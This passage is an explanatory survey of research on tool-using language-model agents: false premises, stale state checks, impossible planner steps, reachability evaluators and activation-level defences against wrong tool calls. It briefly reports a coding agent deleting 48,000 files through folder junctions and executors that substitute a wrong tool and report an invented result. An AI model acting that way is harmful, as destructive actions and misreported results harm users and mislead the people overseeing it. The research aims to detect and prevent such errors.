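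StateMirror may miss a false premise if no call expresses it as a condition that a program can test. In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a code repository at step 2. The command had no effect and gave no error, so the agent built a website in the wrong folder. Its later calls could write files there without errors because the folder existed. The first error appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository. Across all the failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7 and the first visible sign at about step 16.

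### Services the application cannot inspect

StateMirror relies on a workspace that it can read freely. A remote booking service may offer no way to check whether a seat is free except by trying to book it. Even when a service offers lookups, each one requires a network request and may need permission or cost money.

An application can instead check a call against facts it has already verified. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a record of these facts and attaches two conditions to each tool. The precondition must hold in the record before the tool can run, and the postcondition must hold for the result before the system adds it to the record. For instance, a tool that cancels an order could require an order number from an earlier verified lookup, which would rule out an invented one. But the record shows only what was true at the time of the lookup, and another person may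 have cancelled the order since.

With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed 45.45% of the tasks on managing code repositories in one benchmark, compared with 39.39% for the next best method. The scores are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that there were 33 tasks and that ToolGate completed only two more. ToolGate also changes how the system searches for tools, so the preconditions may not account for the gain.

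Somebody also has to write the preconditions. Preconditions go back to STRIPS, an early planning system that described each action by the conditions it needed and the effects it produced. *Contract2Tool* (2026) points out that earlier work on agents' tools usually assumes such descriptions are available, and tries instead to learn them automatically from observable evidence about the tools. A wrongly learned condition could block valid calls or let bad ones through.

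### When the state changes after the check

A condition can change between the check and the call, which security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) found that 56 of 66 office, travel and banking tasks were vulnerable to this, because the agent read something early on and later acted as if it were still true. The gap between two such calls averaged 1.70 seconds in their tests. Combining the calls into one tool reduced it to 0.07 seconds.

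Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested what happens when the environment changes between an agent's check and its action. For example, an agent might cancel a job because its check showed the job still waiting in a queue, just as the job starts. Of every 11 scripted test cases, 5 contained a harmful change, 5 a harmless one and 1 no change.

| Method | Unsafe actions, all cases | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
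|---|---|---|
| Act without checking | 45.5% | 0% |
| Check, then act | 45.5% | 0% |
| Act only if the record's version number is unchanged | 0% | 80% |
| Act only if the safety conditions still hold | 0% | 0% |

The separate check prevented none of the harmful actions, since 45.5% is 5/11. The last method avoids the gap by putting the condition in the database command itself, as in "cancel this job if its status is still 'queued'". But it checks only the conditions that developers include, and all five hazards they had left out got through.

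The researchers forced these changes to arrive at the worst moment. When changes came at random times instead, acting right after a check was unsafe in at most 0.2% of attempts, compared with up to 66.0% without a check. A coding agent working alone in its own folder probably faces even less risk, but the risk grows when several agents or people edit the same files.

The same experiments support specific warnings like StateMirror's. After a block, four small models retried the unsafe action in 48.2% of cases when the message contained only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate was 1.6% when the message gave the failed condition and its current value.

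### Valid calls that are still unwise

A call can satisfy every condition and still do the wrong thing. Suppose an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, but someone has inserted a line near the top since the agent read it. Lines 40 to 52 still exist, so the edit goes through and overwrites the wrong text. In tests by Althoubi, when lines had shifted, edits by line number corrupted the file without raising an error in 99.1% of cases. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced never did so when the match had to be exact and unique, because a misplaced quotation failed to match.

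Developers can make a tool call easier to check by requiring the model to state more of its assumptions in the call. A stricter editing tool with this kind of requirement made only one silent mistake in 8,320 trials. But it also refused many edits it could have made, applying 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for a more permissive tool.

Other mistakes depend on what a call does. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes one example. A junction is a folder entry that points to another folder, so deleting what seems to be inside one can delete files elsewhere. Because those files exist, checking for their existence doesn't prevent the mistake.

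Developers can turn some judgements about consequences into rules. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested an agent that could not run data-changing tools until a call to `log_verification` had succeeded. In 96 runs, the agent made no unauthorised changes but completed only 49% of its tasks.

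## Rejecting impossible steps from a separate planner

A separate planner that writes the steps in advance can include one that no available tool can perform. If the executor turns that step into a call that runs, the call can pass a pre-execution check, and later steps may then rely on its result. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) lists "unrealistic planning" among the common faults of such systems, meaning plausible steps that the receiving agents cannot carry out.

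### A three-step plan with a missing tool

Suppose a user wants to email Ana the driest day in Paris this week. The tool list has `find_city`, which returns a city's coordinates, `get_weather`, which returns the current weather, and `send_email`. The planner writes:

1. Call `find_city` for Paris.
2. Call `get_forecast` for the next seven days with the coordinates from step 1.
3. Call `send_email` to tell Ana the driest day from step 2.

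Step 1 works, but `get_forecast` doesn't exist. The executor has four main options.

| Response | What happens at step 2 | What happens at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | The executor calls `get_forecast` and gets an error | There is no forecast to use, so an executor that carries on has to invent a day |
| Substitute | The executor calls `get_weather` and gets today's reading | Ana receives an email naming today as the driest day |
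| Refuse | The executor makes no call and reports the missing tool | Nobody receives an email |
| Ask for a new plan | The executor tells the planner why the step is impossible | The planner asks the user whether today's weather would do |

Checking tool names against the list of available tools blocks a call to a missing tool named in the planner's step, but it doesn't block a call to a listed tool that the model substitutes. Substitution is sometimes right, for instance when the step requires a forecast tool and the list has one under another name.

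Developers give executors different instructions for handling steps they can't carry out. In *Plan-and-Patch* (2026), the executor strictly follows the planned actions and arguments, and the run ends after too many invalid actions. The executor's prompt in *E³-Orch* (2026) tells it to return "FAILED" with a reason if it can't complete its step, and not to attempt anything beyond that step. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a sub-agent can answer "revise" if a different task or more resources would help, or "stop" if the current path is hopeless.

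Requesting a new plan helps only if the planner can use the information it receives. In *Collaborating with language models for embodied reasoning* (Dasgupta, Kaeser-Chen and colleagues, 2023), a language model directed a simple agent in a grid world. Given all the necessary information, a planner with 7 billion parameters chose the right object 58% of the time, and one with 70 billion did so 96% of the time.

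Executors don't always follow their plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), only 22% to 45% of runs with a general-purpose executor kept the structure of the declared plan. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes a robot controller that succeeded just as often when the researchers erased every planned endpoint. A simple attempt to make it depend on those endpoints cut its success rate to 15%. An executor that strays from its plan may avoid a bad step by luck, but it weakens any check on the plan, because the steps it runs may not be the ones that passed the check.

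In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) prove that, under their assumptions, the distortion of information over a series of tool calls grows in proportion to the number of calls, not exponentially. This is reassuring about gradual loss of accuracy, but in the plan for Ana, step 3 loses its only input at once.

### Estimating whether a target can be reached

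In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) built an evaluator that rejects impossible targets before an agent pursues them. Their agents use reinforcement learning and move through small grid worlds. A target is a state of the world, such as being on a particular square with a sword in hand. The agents are not language models and call no tools, but they have a similar division of labour, in which a generator proposes targets and the rest of the agent uses them to plan.

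In the main test world, the agent crosses a field of lava, collects a sword and a shield, which it can't drop, and fights a monster. Some of the generator's targets can never exist, such as a grid with no agent in it. Others are real states that the agent can no longer reach, such as being without the sword after picking it up. The closest parallels among tool calls are calling a tool that doesn't exist and trying to cancel an order that has already shipped.

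The evaluator is a small neural network that takes the current state and a proposed target, and estimates how many steps the agent would need. It learns by watching the agent move. After each move from state *s* to state *s*′, it updates its estimate for a target *g*:

*D*(*s*, *g*) ← 1 + *D*(*s*′, *g*),

where *D* is the number of steps to the target. If *s*′ matches the target, *D*(*s*′, *g*) is 0. If the episode ends at *s*′ without reaching the target, it is infinite. A state one move from the target therefore gets an estimate of 1, and the state before it gets 2. If the agent can never reach the target, nothing brings the count back to zero. An estimate of 5 becomes 6, then 7, and continues to rise, so the evaluator learns that the target is impossible without any human labels.

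The network's output is a histogram with 16 bins, which give the probability of needing one step, two steps and so on. The last bin covers everything longer, including never. Adding up the first τ bins gives the probability of reaching the target within τ steps:

*P*(*D* ≤ τ) = *P*(*D* = 1) + … + *P*(*D* = τ).

So the same network can serve both an agent that imagines a single step ahead and one that plans much further. But with only 16 bins, it can't distinguish a target 20 steps away from an impossible one, and crossing the 12 × 12 grid from corner to corner takes at least 22 moves.

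### Training the evaluator on impossible targets

The evaluator also needs to see impossible targets in training. Reinforcement learning researchers often reuse experience by taking a move the agent really made and pretending that it was heading for some other target. If those targets all come from the agent's own experience, the evaluator never sees the ones that the generator makes up. Zhao and colleagues therefore mix three sources:

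- Half of the targets come from the same episode and teach the evaluator about short distances.
- A quarter come from other episodes in the same layout. For example, a state with the shield but no sword becomes the target for an agent that already has the sword.
- A quarter come from the generator, including targets that cannot exist.

The best mixture of targets varied by agent and environment. In the sword world, one agent did best without the generator's targets and another did best without those from other episodes. In a simpler world, where the agent always starts with both items, results improved with more of the generator's targets. A developer who doesn't know which kind of impossible target is more common would probably choose the full mixture, as Zhao and colleagues did.

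### Results in the grid worlds

The researchers added the evaluator to three existing agents. The first, Skipper, links many candidate targets into a map and chooses a route. They trained it on 50 layouts for 1.5 million moves, then tested it on 80 new layouts with four densities of lava. About 3% of its generator's targets could never exist and about 5% were out of reach. With the evaluator, Skipper chose such targets less often and succeeded more often in the new layouts. Zhao and colleagues averaged the results over 20 training runs but published them as curves, so the exact gains are unclear.

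LEAP, the second agent, plans a single chain of targets, and one impossible target makes the whole chain impossible. If 8% of targets are impossible, a random chain of three has a 22% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.92³). The risk may be higher in practice, because LEAP searches for the shortest chain and an impossible target can look like a shortcut. LEAP failed so often in the sword world that the researchers shrank the grid to 8 × 8. The evaluator helped there, though less than in the simpler world.

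The third agent, Dyna, learns partly from imagined moves. The evaluator discards an imagined move if the chance of reaching the resulting state in one step is below 5%. Discarding these moves made Dyna's estimates of future reward more accurate and improved its performance.

Two of the eight sets of experiments measured only the evaluator's accuracy as an agent moved at random. Zhao and colleagues also added the evaluator to DreamerV2, a more complex agent, but lacked the computing power to produce results.

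### What would have to hold for tool calls

Zhao and colleagues leave targets that are actions to future work, and a planned tool call is an action. A developer could restate step 2 of the email plan as a state, "the agent has a seven-day forecast for Paris", but the method would still depend on several conditions:

- **A program can recognise success.** In a grid world, it only has to compare two states. For the email plan, it would have to distinguish a forecast from today's reading. Otherwise an executor that substitutes `get_weather` would teach the evaluator that the step is possible.
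- **The agent can practise safely.** A simulator can supply 1.5 million moves at little cost, but nobody would let an agent send that many emails or payments to learn which ones fail.
- **The estimates stay valid.** Adding a forecast tool makes an impossible step possible overnight, so the evaluator would need the tool list as an input or new training after each change.
- **The planner has an alternative.** The grid agents can generate another target or explore at random. Random exploration with a company's booking system would be a bad idea.

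A learned evaluator would add little for tool names that aren't on the list, because a name check catches those exactly. It would be more useful for steps that name a real tool but can't succeed. Robotics has some precedent for this. *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (2023) reports that earlier systems gave language-model planners feedback from affordance functions, which estimate what a robot can do in its current situation, but still failed often in open-ended worlds. None of the works discussed here tests a learned evaluator on plans made of tool calls.

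### Weak planners and weak executors

Evidence on planner errors in language models comes mostly from comparing stronger and weaker planners. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired different models as planner and executor on 84 banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. Most pairs completed about 65% or more of the tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner and the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash as executor, the pair completed around 50%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, success was only about 30%, even with the better Gemini 2.5 Flash as executor.

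This suggests that a good executor can't make up for a weak planner. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of invented steps, since a weak planner may also forget steps or put them in the wrong order. The researchers had also removed some tasks that no system completed, which makes the benchmark a poor test of refusal.

PEAR also varied which component could see the earlier steps of the same task. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

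| Planner and executor | No memory | Planner only | Separate memory for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 69.5 | 86.6 | 85.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 71.8 | 85.2 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.3 | 57.5 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles | 24.5 | 44.3 | 54.8 |

Giving the planner a memory added between 11 and 34 points in all nine pairs tested, probably because a planner without one has no record of failed steps and may plan them again. Dong and colleagues conclude that memory makes no difference to the executor. That fits the results for the GPT and DeepSeek pairs, but both Gemini pairs in the table did about 10 points better when the executor had a memory too.

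Good plans aren't enough. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), executors given human-written plans still completed only 36.4% of the tasks. *Plan-and-Act* (2025), however, found that extra training data for a web executor soon brought diminishing returns, and suggests that plan quality limited performance more than the executor did. Whether the planner or the executor matters more probably depends on how hard the individual steps are.

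### Planning without a necessary tool

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests invented steps more directly. The researchers removed a necessary tool and asked models for a complete plan, so the right response was to refuse. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused in 75% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 65%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16% and a Qwen3-VL model with 30 billion parameters in 2%. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better in *AgentAbstain*, but it was carrying out the task rather than only planning it, and a model may notice more easily that a tool is missing when it has to use that tool.

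Sun and colleagues also tried correcting plans before execution. Gemini 3 Pro criticised each plan, the original model revised it once, and an executor ran both versions. On τ², the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans judged correct rose from 43.0% to 83.5%, but its average reward for completed tasks rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. The other two models' average rewards rose by 0.03 and 0.07. A large gain in judged plan correctness may therefore bring only a small gain in task performance.

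Even these gains may be overstated. The critic was instructed not to leak hidden information, so it seems to have had answers that a critic in ordinary use would lack.

### Full plans and single steps with unreliable tools

Planning one step at a time may help with bad plans, because the agent should notice problems sooner. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* tested this with four models on five sets of questions that required looking up facts. It made the tools less reliable by either requiring search terms to match the database exactly or returning one document per search instead of ten.

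Planning step by step had no consistent advantage over full planning. Its accuracy held up worse in 13 of the 20 comparisons, though usually by very little. The largest differences involved Gemini-3-Flash. On the GraphQ questions, its accuracy fell by 0.178 when it planned step by step (from 0.577 to 0.399) and by 0.078 when it wrote full plans (from 0.749 to 0.671). On questions that combined several documents, however, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 0.067 with full planning and rose by 0.014 with step-by-step planning.

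Even with reliable tools, Gemini repeated a call with the same arguments on 35.8% of the GraphQ questions when planning step by step, and on none when writing full plans. The researchers suggest that an agent that has to rewrite the whole remaining plan is more likely to reconsider its approach. Full planning also used a third to half as many tokens.

These experiments test tool errors, not planner errors. The full-plan agent replans only when a call returns no valid result. In the email plan, `get_weather` would return a valid result, so the substitution would not trigger a new plan. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) also tests tool errors, by replacing a required tool with a corrupted one and leaving the agent to find another way to complete the task.

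Full plans do lose more accuracy than single steps when the model cannot replan. Sun and colleagues had models write a full plan in one go, without running any of it. When irrelevant tools were added to the list, GPT-5's share of correct full plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its accuracy on single steps fell from 85.3% to 78.7%. Across all 12 models, the average drops were about 6 points for full plans and 1 point for single steps. The two sets of results are compatible if the main weakness of full planning is that the model cannot revise the plan.

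### When the checker is wrong

A checker that rejects impossible steps will also make mistakes. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) measures how much wrong corrections harm a planner. In its method, a language model plans routes through practice mazes, and a program finds the first illegal move in each route. A symbolic solver, which follows exact rules, then supplies the correct answer, for example that only north and south are possible from cell (3, 4). The method adds each correction to the prompt as a worked example and keeps the prompt fixed after 60 practice mazes.

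The researchers then replaced some of the corrections with random errors and tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 new mazes.

| Source of the corrections | Plans with no illegal move (%) |
|---|---|
| Symbolic solver | 57 |
| Solver, 10% corrupted | 51 |
| Solver, 20% corrupted | 47 |
| Solver, 50% corrupted | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 |

With 100 mazes, the drop from 57 to 51 could be chance, but the drop to 36 is too large to be. Corrections from Sonnet, a stronger language model that could see the whole maze, were about as useful as the solver's corrections when half of the solver's were corrupted. The comparison doesn't include Haiku without any corrections, so it is unclear whether the worst corrections were still better than none.

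A reliable program also made the test easier by always locating the first illegal move, so only the correction could be wrong. A language model that had to find the error as well might do worse. Kumar and Cohen also used corrections only to build the prompt, whereas a checker that runs during a task can reject good steps, and the chance of this grows with the length of the plan. If it wrongly rejects 5% of good steps, independently of one another, about 40% of sound ten-step plans will lose at least one step (1 − 0.95¹⁰). None of the experiments here measures how wrong rejections affect tool plans.

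### Training an executor on bad plans

Another defence, suggested by noise training, is to corrupt plans deliberately and train the executor to reject the corrupted steps. None of the works discussed here does this for an executor that calls tools, but several use similar methods.

*Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) trains a model to call tools before the user has finished the request. Some training examples contain a wrong early call that the model later changes or withdraws. This teaches the model to correct its own calls when they were based on incomplete information, but not to question a planner's instructions. *From Failures to Supervision* (2026) creates training data for planners of physical tasks by moving objects or making actions fail, without changing the plan.

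In *SCOPE* (2025), an agent in a text-based crafting game learned from subgoals generated by a language model. These were often imperfect, though not deliberately corrupted, and carefully designed subgoals raised the success rate by only 2%. An executor can evidently learn from imperfect plans, but an imperfect subgoal is still achievable, unlike a call to a missing forecast tool.

*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) could be used to test such an executor. The benchmark has 10,626 cases and 14 types of error, including mistakes in how planned steps depend on one another. Models have to locate the error and recover from it, and even the best ones struggled when errors spread over several turns.

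A direct experiment would take working plans, replace one tool name in some of them with a tool the executor doesn't have, and change the correct response at that step to a request for a new plan. Other plans could instead name a real tool that returns the wrong kind of result, such as `get_weather` when the step needs a weekly forecast. Many plans would have to stay intact, or the executor might learn to object to everything. The test should use kinds of corruption not seen in training, and count both the bad steps the executor carries out and the good steps it rejects.

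## Correction inside the model, and whether gains survive a changed tool list

Developers usually test a defence with the tool list they used to build it, but tools later get new names and descriptions. Qi and colleagues tested five existing defences on six versions of the same tool lists. All five reduced errors on the original version, but none reduced average errors across all six. Two of them, LinSteer and PRISMS, correct the model by changing its internal activations. The researchers then proposed EscapeGuard, which also works inside the model and did much better, although the comparison favours it in some ways.

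### Six versions of one weather tool

In one test case, a user asks for the wind speed and temperature at a pair of coordinates on 13 December 2019. The correct tool gives past weather by coordinates, but the list also includes tools for past weather by city and forecasts by coordinates. The correct tool changes as follows.

| Tool list | The correct weather tool |
|---|---|
| Original | `weather.get_by_coordinates_date`, with the arguments `coordinates` and `date` and the description "Retrieves the historical weather data based on coordinates and date" |
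| New tool name | `geo_obs_historical`, otherwise unchanged |
| New description | "Query multi-parameter observations for a given geographic point and calendar date", otherwise unchanged |
| New argument names | `geo_point` and `temporal_ref`, otherwise unchanged |
| All three changes | `geo_obs_historical` with the new description and argument names |
| Added distractors | Unchanged, but the list also has `weather.get_coordinates_date_summary` and `weather.coordinates_date_model` |

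The researchers made six versions of each of about 1,000 requests from BFCL and Seal-Tools, and ran each of the roughly 6,000 resulting cases three times. GPT-5.6-Terra drafted the changes, and two of the researchers checked them. In every case, the correct tool is on the list and its description is accurate.

For four of the lists, the error rate is the share of requests for which the model chose a wrong or nonexistent tool. For the two lists with new argument names, it also includes calls to the right tool with faulty arguments. If *s* is the share of requests with a wrong or nonexistent tool and *u* is the share of calls to the right tool with faulty arguments, the combined rate is *s* + (1 − *s*) × *u*. For example, unmodified Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tool for 26.4% of requests with new argument names, and 26.8% of its calls to the right tool had faulty arguments, so its combined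 rate was 46.1%. The overall mean therefore mixes two measures, but counting only wrong tools leads to the same conclusions.

### How LinSteer and PRISMS change activations

LinSteer is the name Qi and colleagues give to a method from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. It uses the hidden state, which is the list of numbers that a network holds for a token at a given layer. For each tool, the method runs two or three example requests, records the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, and averages these into a tool vector. To move the model from tool *a* to tool *b*, it changes the hidden state *h* once, just before the model starts writing:

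*h* ← *h* + α(*v*_b − *v*_a),

where *v*_a and *v*_b are the two tool vectors and α sets the strength.

In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this switched the call to the chosen tool for 56% to 78% of tool pairs. Most of the chosen tools were deliberately unsuited to the request, so this result measures control over which tool the model names. In a separate test of 20 airline tasks, Wu and colleagues replaced the model's choice with the tool whose vector was closest to the request's hidden state. Changes in success across five models ranged from −30 to +5 points, and none was statistically significant. They also found that tool vectors transferred less well after the tools were renamed.

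*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISMS, which steers a model only when it predicts a tool-use error. Before the model writes anything, a detector uses a small set of neurons to estimate the risk that the model will make an unnecessary call or omit a necessary one. If the risk exceeds a threshold, PRISMS adds a correction to the activations in several layers. The correction points from the average activations in failed cases towards the average in correct ones.

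The detector matters because steering every request changes how readily the model makes any call. Without it, steering Qwen3-14B reduced the rate of calls made when no tools were available from 42.0% to 2.3%, but it also reduced correct calls when a tool was needed from 76.7% to 58.1%. With the detector, unnecessary calls across six models fell from 13.1% to 2.6% and correct calls rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. Steering had no effect on wrong argument values.

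PRISMS corrects the model's decision whether to make a call, not its choice of tool. The six tool lists always contain a suitable tool, so they don't test whether PRISMS prevents calls when no tool fits.

### Lower errors on the original list, higher errors elsewhere

The other three defences involve training. Relign teaches the model to decline, PALADIN teaches it to recover from failures, and Gorilla fine-tunes it on requests paired with retrieved tool documentation. Qi and colleagues applied all five defences to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, using only the original tool lists for training and calibration.

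Averaged over the ten combinations of defence and model, errors fell by 8.0 points on the original tool list but rose by an average of 2.7 points on each of the other five. The mean over all six lists therefore rose by about 0.9 points. It rose in all ten combinations, although the increases for PRISMS (0.3 points on Llama and 0.2 on Qwen) could be due to chance. Qi and colleagues call this pattern hallucination escape, in which a defence reduces errors with some tool lists but increases them with others, so the average does not improve.

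The table shows Llama's error rates as percentages. It includes RoTTuning, a form of noise training that the researchers added as a sixth comparison.

| Tool list | Unmodified | Relign | RoTTuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.7 | 14.6 | 14.5 |
| New tool name | 50.4 | 55.2 | 35.3 |
| New description | 31.5 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| New argument names | 46.1 | 44.7 | 36.0 |
| All three changes | 59.6 | 64.2 | 50.7 |
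| Added distractors | 38.0 | 41.3 | 43.1 |
| Mean | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.8 |

A new tool name more than doubled the error rate of the unmodified model, and Relign made this worse by 4.8 points. But the published formula seems to count declining as an error whenever the right tool is on the list. If Relign's model was given `geo_obs_historical` and asked for different tools, the formula would count that the same as calling a nonexistent tool. Declining would still be wrong, but it does less harm than a wrong call. The results don't show how many of Relign's errors came from declining.

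The mean also gives all six lists equal weight, so only a sixth of the test uses the original list unchanged. Suppose instead that a share *w* of a developer's requests uses the original list and the rest is spread evenly over the other five. The average defence then reduces errors overall if 8.0*w* > 2.7(1 − *w*), or *w* is above about 25%. For individual defences, the threshold ranges from 19% to 31%. These defences would therefore still help a developer whose tools rarely change, but might not help one who connects an agent to new servers every week.

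The researchers also tested 120 pairs of related requests that share a tool list but need different tools, such as finding the capital of Brazil and finding its largest city. When one of the five defences corrected an error on the first request, it introduced an error on the second in 37% to 50% of cases. In this test, however, Llama's total errors over the 240 requests still fell from 103 to between 84 and 90, depending on the defence, although for some defences a decrease this small could be due to chance.

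### What RoTTuning's results mean for noise training

RoTTuning was the only one of these six defences to lower the mean, which fell from 41.4% to 35.8% on Llama and by 5.2 points on Qwen. RoTTuning still cut errors on the original list about as much as Relign did.

On changed tool lists, errors fell where names had changed, by 15.1 points with new tool names and by 10.1 with new argument names. They rose by 3.7 points with rewritten descriptions and by 5.1 with distractors. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that noise training helps most with the kinds of noise it includes, since RoTTuning's noise mainly affects names.

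It is less clear why RoTTuning did worse than no defence on the other two lists. A model that has learned to rely less on names may depend more on the exact wording of descriptions, and so have more trouble when that wording changes or when a distractor has a similar description. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Noise training should therefore probably alter descriptions as well as names. Lv and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model. In their test, a tool kept a familiar name but its description forbade using it. After 800 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on tool lists with this change was 50.4 points lower than on unchanged ones. When part of the training data had rewritten names and descriptions, the gap was 14.9 points. Adding unexpected tool results and unsolvable tasks reduced it to 4.1. These perturbed examples made up 30% of the data, and raising their share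 to 40% made results slightly worse.

### A learned preference for familiar tools

Qi and colleagues attribute hallucination escape to preferences a model has before it sees the tool list. To measure the strength of a preference, they sample ten answers without the list and calculate the share that name the model's preferred tool. For arguments, they give the model the tool's name but hide its schema, and measure how often it invents the same argument names.

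A strong preference for a tool does no harm while that tool is on the list, but it can lead to errors when the tool is replaced. The researchers divided 300 requests into fifths by strength of preference. When the preferred tool was on the list, Llama's error rate stayed between 4.8% and 6.2% in every fifth. When they replaced each preferred tool with an equivalent one under another name, Llama chose wrongly for 18.3% of the requests with the weakest preferences and 79.0% of those with the strongest.

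The five defences made these preferences stronger. Among requests whose favourite tool stayed the same, the average strength on Llama rose by 0.14 with Gorilla, 0.11 with Relign, 0.08 with PALADIN, 0.07 with LinSteer and 0.05 with PRISMS. The overall error rate rose most with Gorilla, by 2.0 points, and least with PRISMS, by 0.3. Across all ten combinations of defence and model, the increases in preference strength and error rate had a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings.

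A correlation across five defences doesn't prove that stronger preferences cause the extra errors, since a defence that changes a model more might increase both. An experiment with LinSteer provides better evidence. The researchers found the direction in Llama's hidden states that separates requests with strong preferences from those with weak ones. They then split LinSteer's correction into the part along this direction and the remainder, and applied each separately.

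| Correction applied | Change in preference | Errors on the original list (points) | Mean over six lists (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LinSteer | +0.07 | −7.6 | +0.7 |
| Only the part along the preference direction | +0.06 | −2.8 | +0.9 |
| Only the remainder | +0.01 | −4.7 | −0.5 |

Removing the preference part kept 4.7 of the 7.6 points gained on the original list and turned the overall increase in errors into a small decrease. New errors on related requests also fell from 38.3% of repairs to 12.3%. These results support the proposed cause, at least for one defence on one model.

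Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) also show, in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, that training can tie a model to particular names. They tested AgentLM-7B, which had learned to shop on a simulated website with two actions, `search` and `click`. When they renamed these to `find` and `press`, its average score fell from 78.9 to 5.5.

### How EscapeGuard raises attention to the tool list

EscapeGuard tries to detect when a model's preference conflicts with the current tool list and, in those cases, makes the model attend more to the list. It works in three steps:

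1. **Mark the definitions.** It records which tokens in the prompt belong to each tool's name, description and schema.
2. **Estimate the conflict.** A probe reads the hidden state of the last input token at one layer, the 20th of 32 in Llama, and produces a score *P* between 0 and 1. The probe is a logistic regression, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state.
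3. **Raise attention.** If *P* is above a threshold, EscapeGuard raises the model's attention to all the tool names and descriptions while the model chooses a tool. Once the model has chosen, a second probe decides whether to do the same for the chosen tool's schema.

The researchers trained the probes on prompts with and without a conflict. On new Llama prompts, the tool probe told the two apart in 87.2% of cases. To check whether it was only reacting to unfamiliar text, they gave it new names that still fitted the preference, such as `retrieve_weather_data` for a model that favoured `fetch_weather_info`. The average score was 0.24 for the preferred name, 0.41 for a new name that fitted and 0.81 for one that conflicted. Novelty raised the score somewhat, but conflict raised it much more.

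The third step uses the model's attention heads, which are the parts that draw information from earlier tokens. A head gives each earlier token a score *z*, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. EscapeGuard changes the scores of the marked tokens to

*z*′ = *z* + λ × (*P* − τ) / (1 − τ) if *P* > τ,

where τ is the threshold and λ is the maximum strength. All other scores stay the same, and if *P* is not above τ, nothing changes.

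The researchers set τ to 0.6 and λ to 1.8. With a conflict score of 0.8, the added bias is

1.8 × (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9.

Softmax uses exponentials, so adding 0.9 multiplies the weight of each marked token by *e*^0.9, or about 2.46, before the weights are rescaled. If the tool names and descriptions previously received 20% of a head's attention, they would then receive 0.2 × 2.46 / (0.2 × 2.46 + 0.8), or about 38%. On Llama prompts with a conflict, measured attention to these tokens rose from 0.18 to 0.41.

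In the weather example, the bias applies equally to `geo_obs_historical` and the two unsuitable tools, so the model still has to work out from the descriptions which one fits.

### What EscapeGuard achieved

EscapeGuard reduced errors on all six lists. The table gives the error rates as percentages.

| Tool list | Llama | Llama with EscapeGuard | Qwen | Qwen with EscapeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
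| Original | 22.7 | 7.5 | 19.4 | 5.7 |
| New tool name | 50.4 | 8.6 | 47.5 | 7.1 |
| New description | 31.5 | 8.1 | 29.3 | 6.2 |
| New argument names | 46.1 | 29.5 | 43.4 | 28.4 |
| All three changes | 59.6 | 25.4 | 56.8 | 23.5 |
| Added distractors | 38.0 | 24.3 | 36.0 | 22.8 |
| Mean | 41.4 | 17.2 | 38.7 | 15.6 |

With EscapeGuard, a new tool name raised Llama's error rate by about one point, compared with almost 28 points without it. In the test with related requests, EscapeGuard cut Llama's errors from 103 to 15. It also roughly halved the mean error rate of two newer open models, from 23.6% to 12.0% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 21.2% to 11.1% for GLM-5.3-Flash. LinSteer and PRISMS slightly raised the mean error rate of both models.

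EscapeGuard added 4% to 6% to the time per token. For Llama, the time rose from 42.3 to 44.8 milliseconds. Training new probes after a model update takes 15 to 25 minutes on one graphics processor.

EscapeGuard's main weakness is wrong argument values. On four benchmarks, it cut Llama's rate of invented argument names from 8.7% to 3.5%, but the rate of wrong values and other faults under valid names fell only from 7.3% to 6.5%. In a separate test, the researchers changed how arguments work, such as making a tool expect temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Missing arguments and wrong data types became much less common, but wrong values fell only from 12.8% to 12.1%. A model that reads the schema more closely can learn that the tool expects Fahrenheit, but it still has to convert the temperature. The schema also doesn't show which city a user has in mind, so EscapeGuard would probably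 do little to stop a model from guessing New York.

Raising attention to the tools reduced unnecessary calls, though it might have been expected to encourage them. On 348 tasks with no suitable tool, Llama's rate of wrong calls fell from 41.3% to 29.6%. That is still high, and the researchers did not run Relign, which was designed for such tasks, on the same set.

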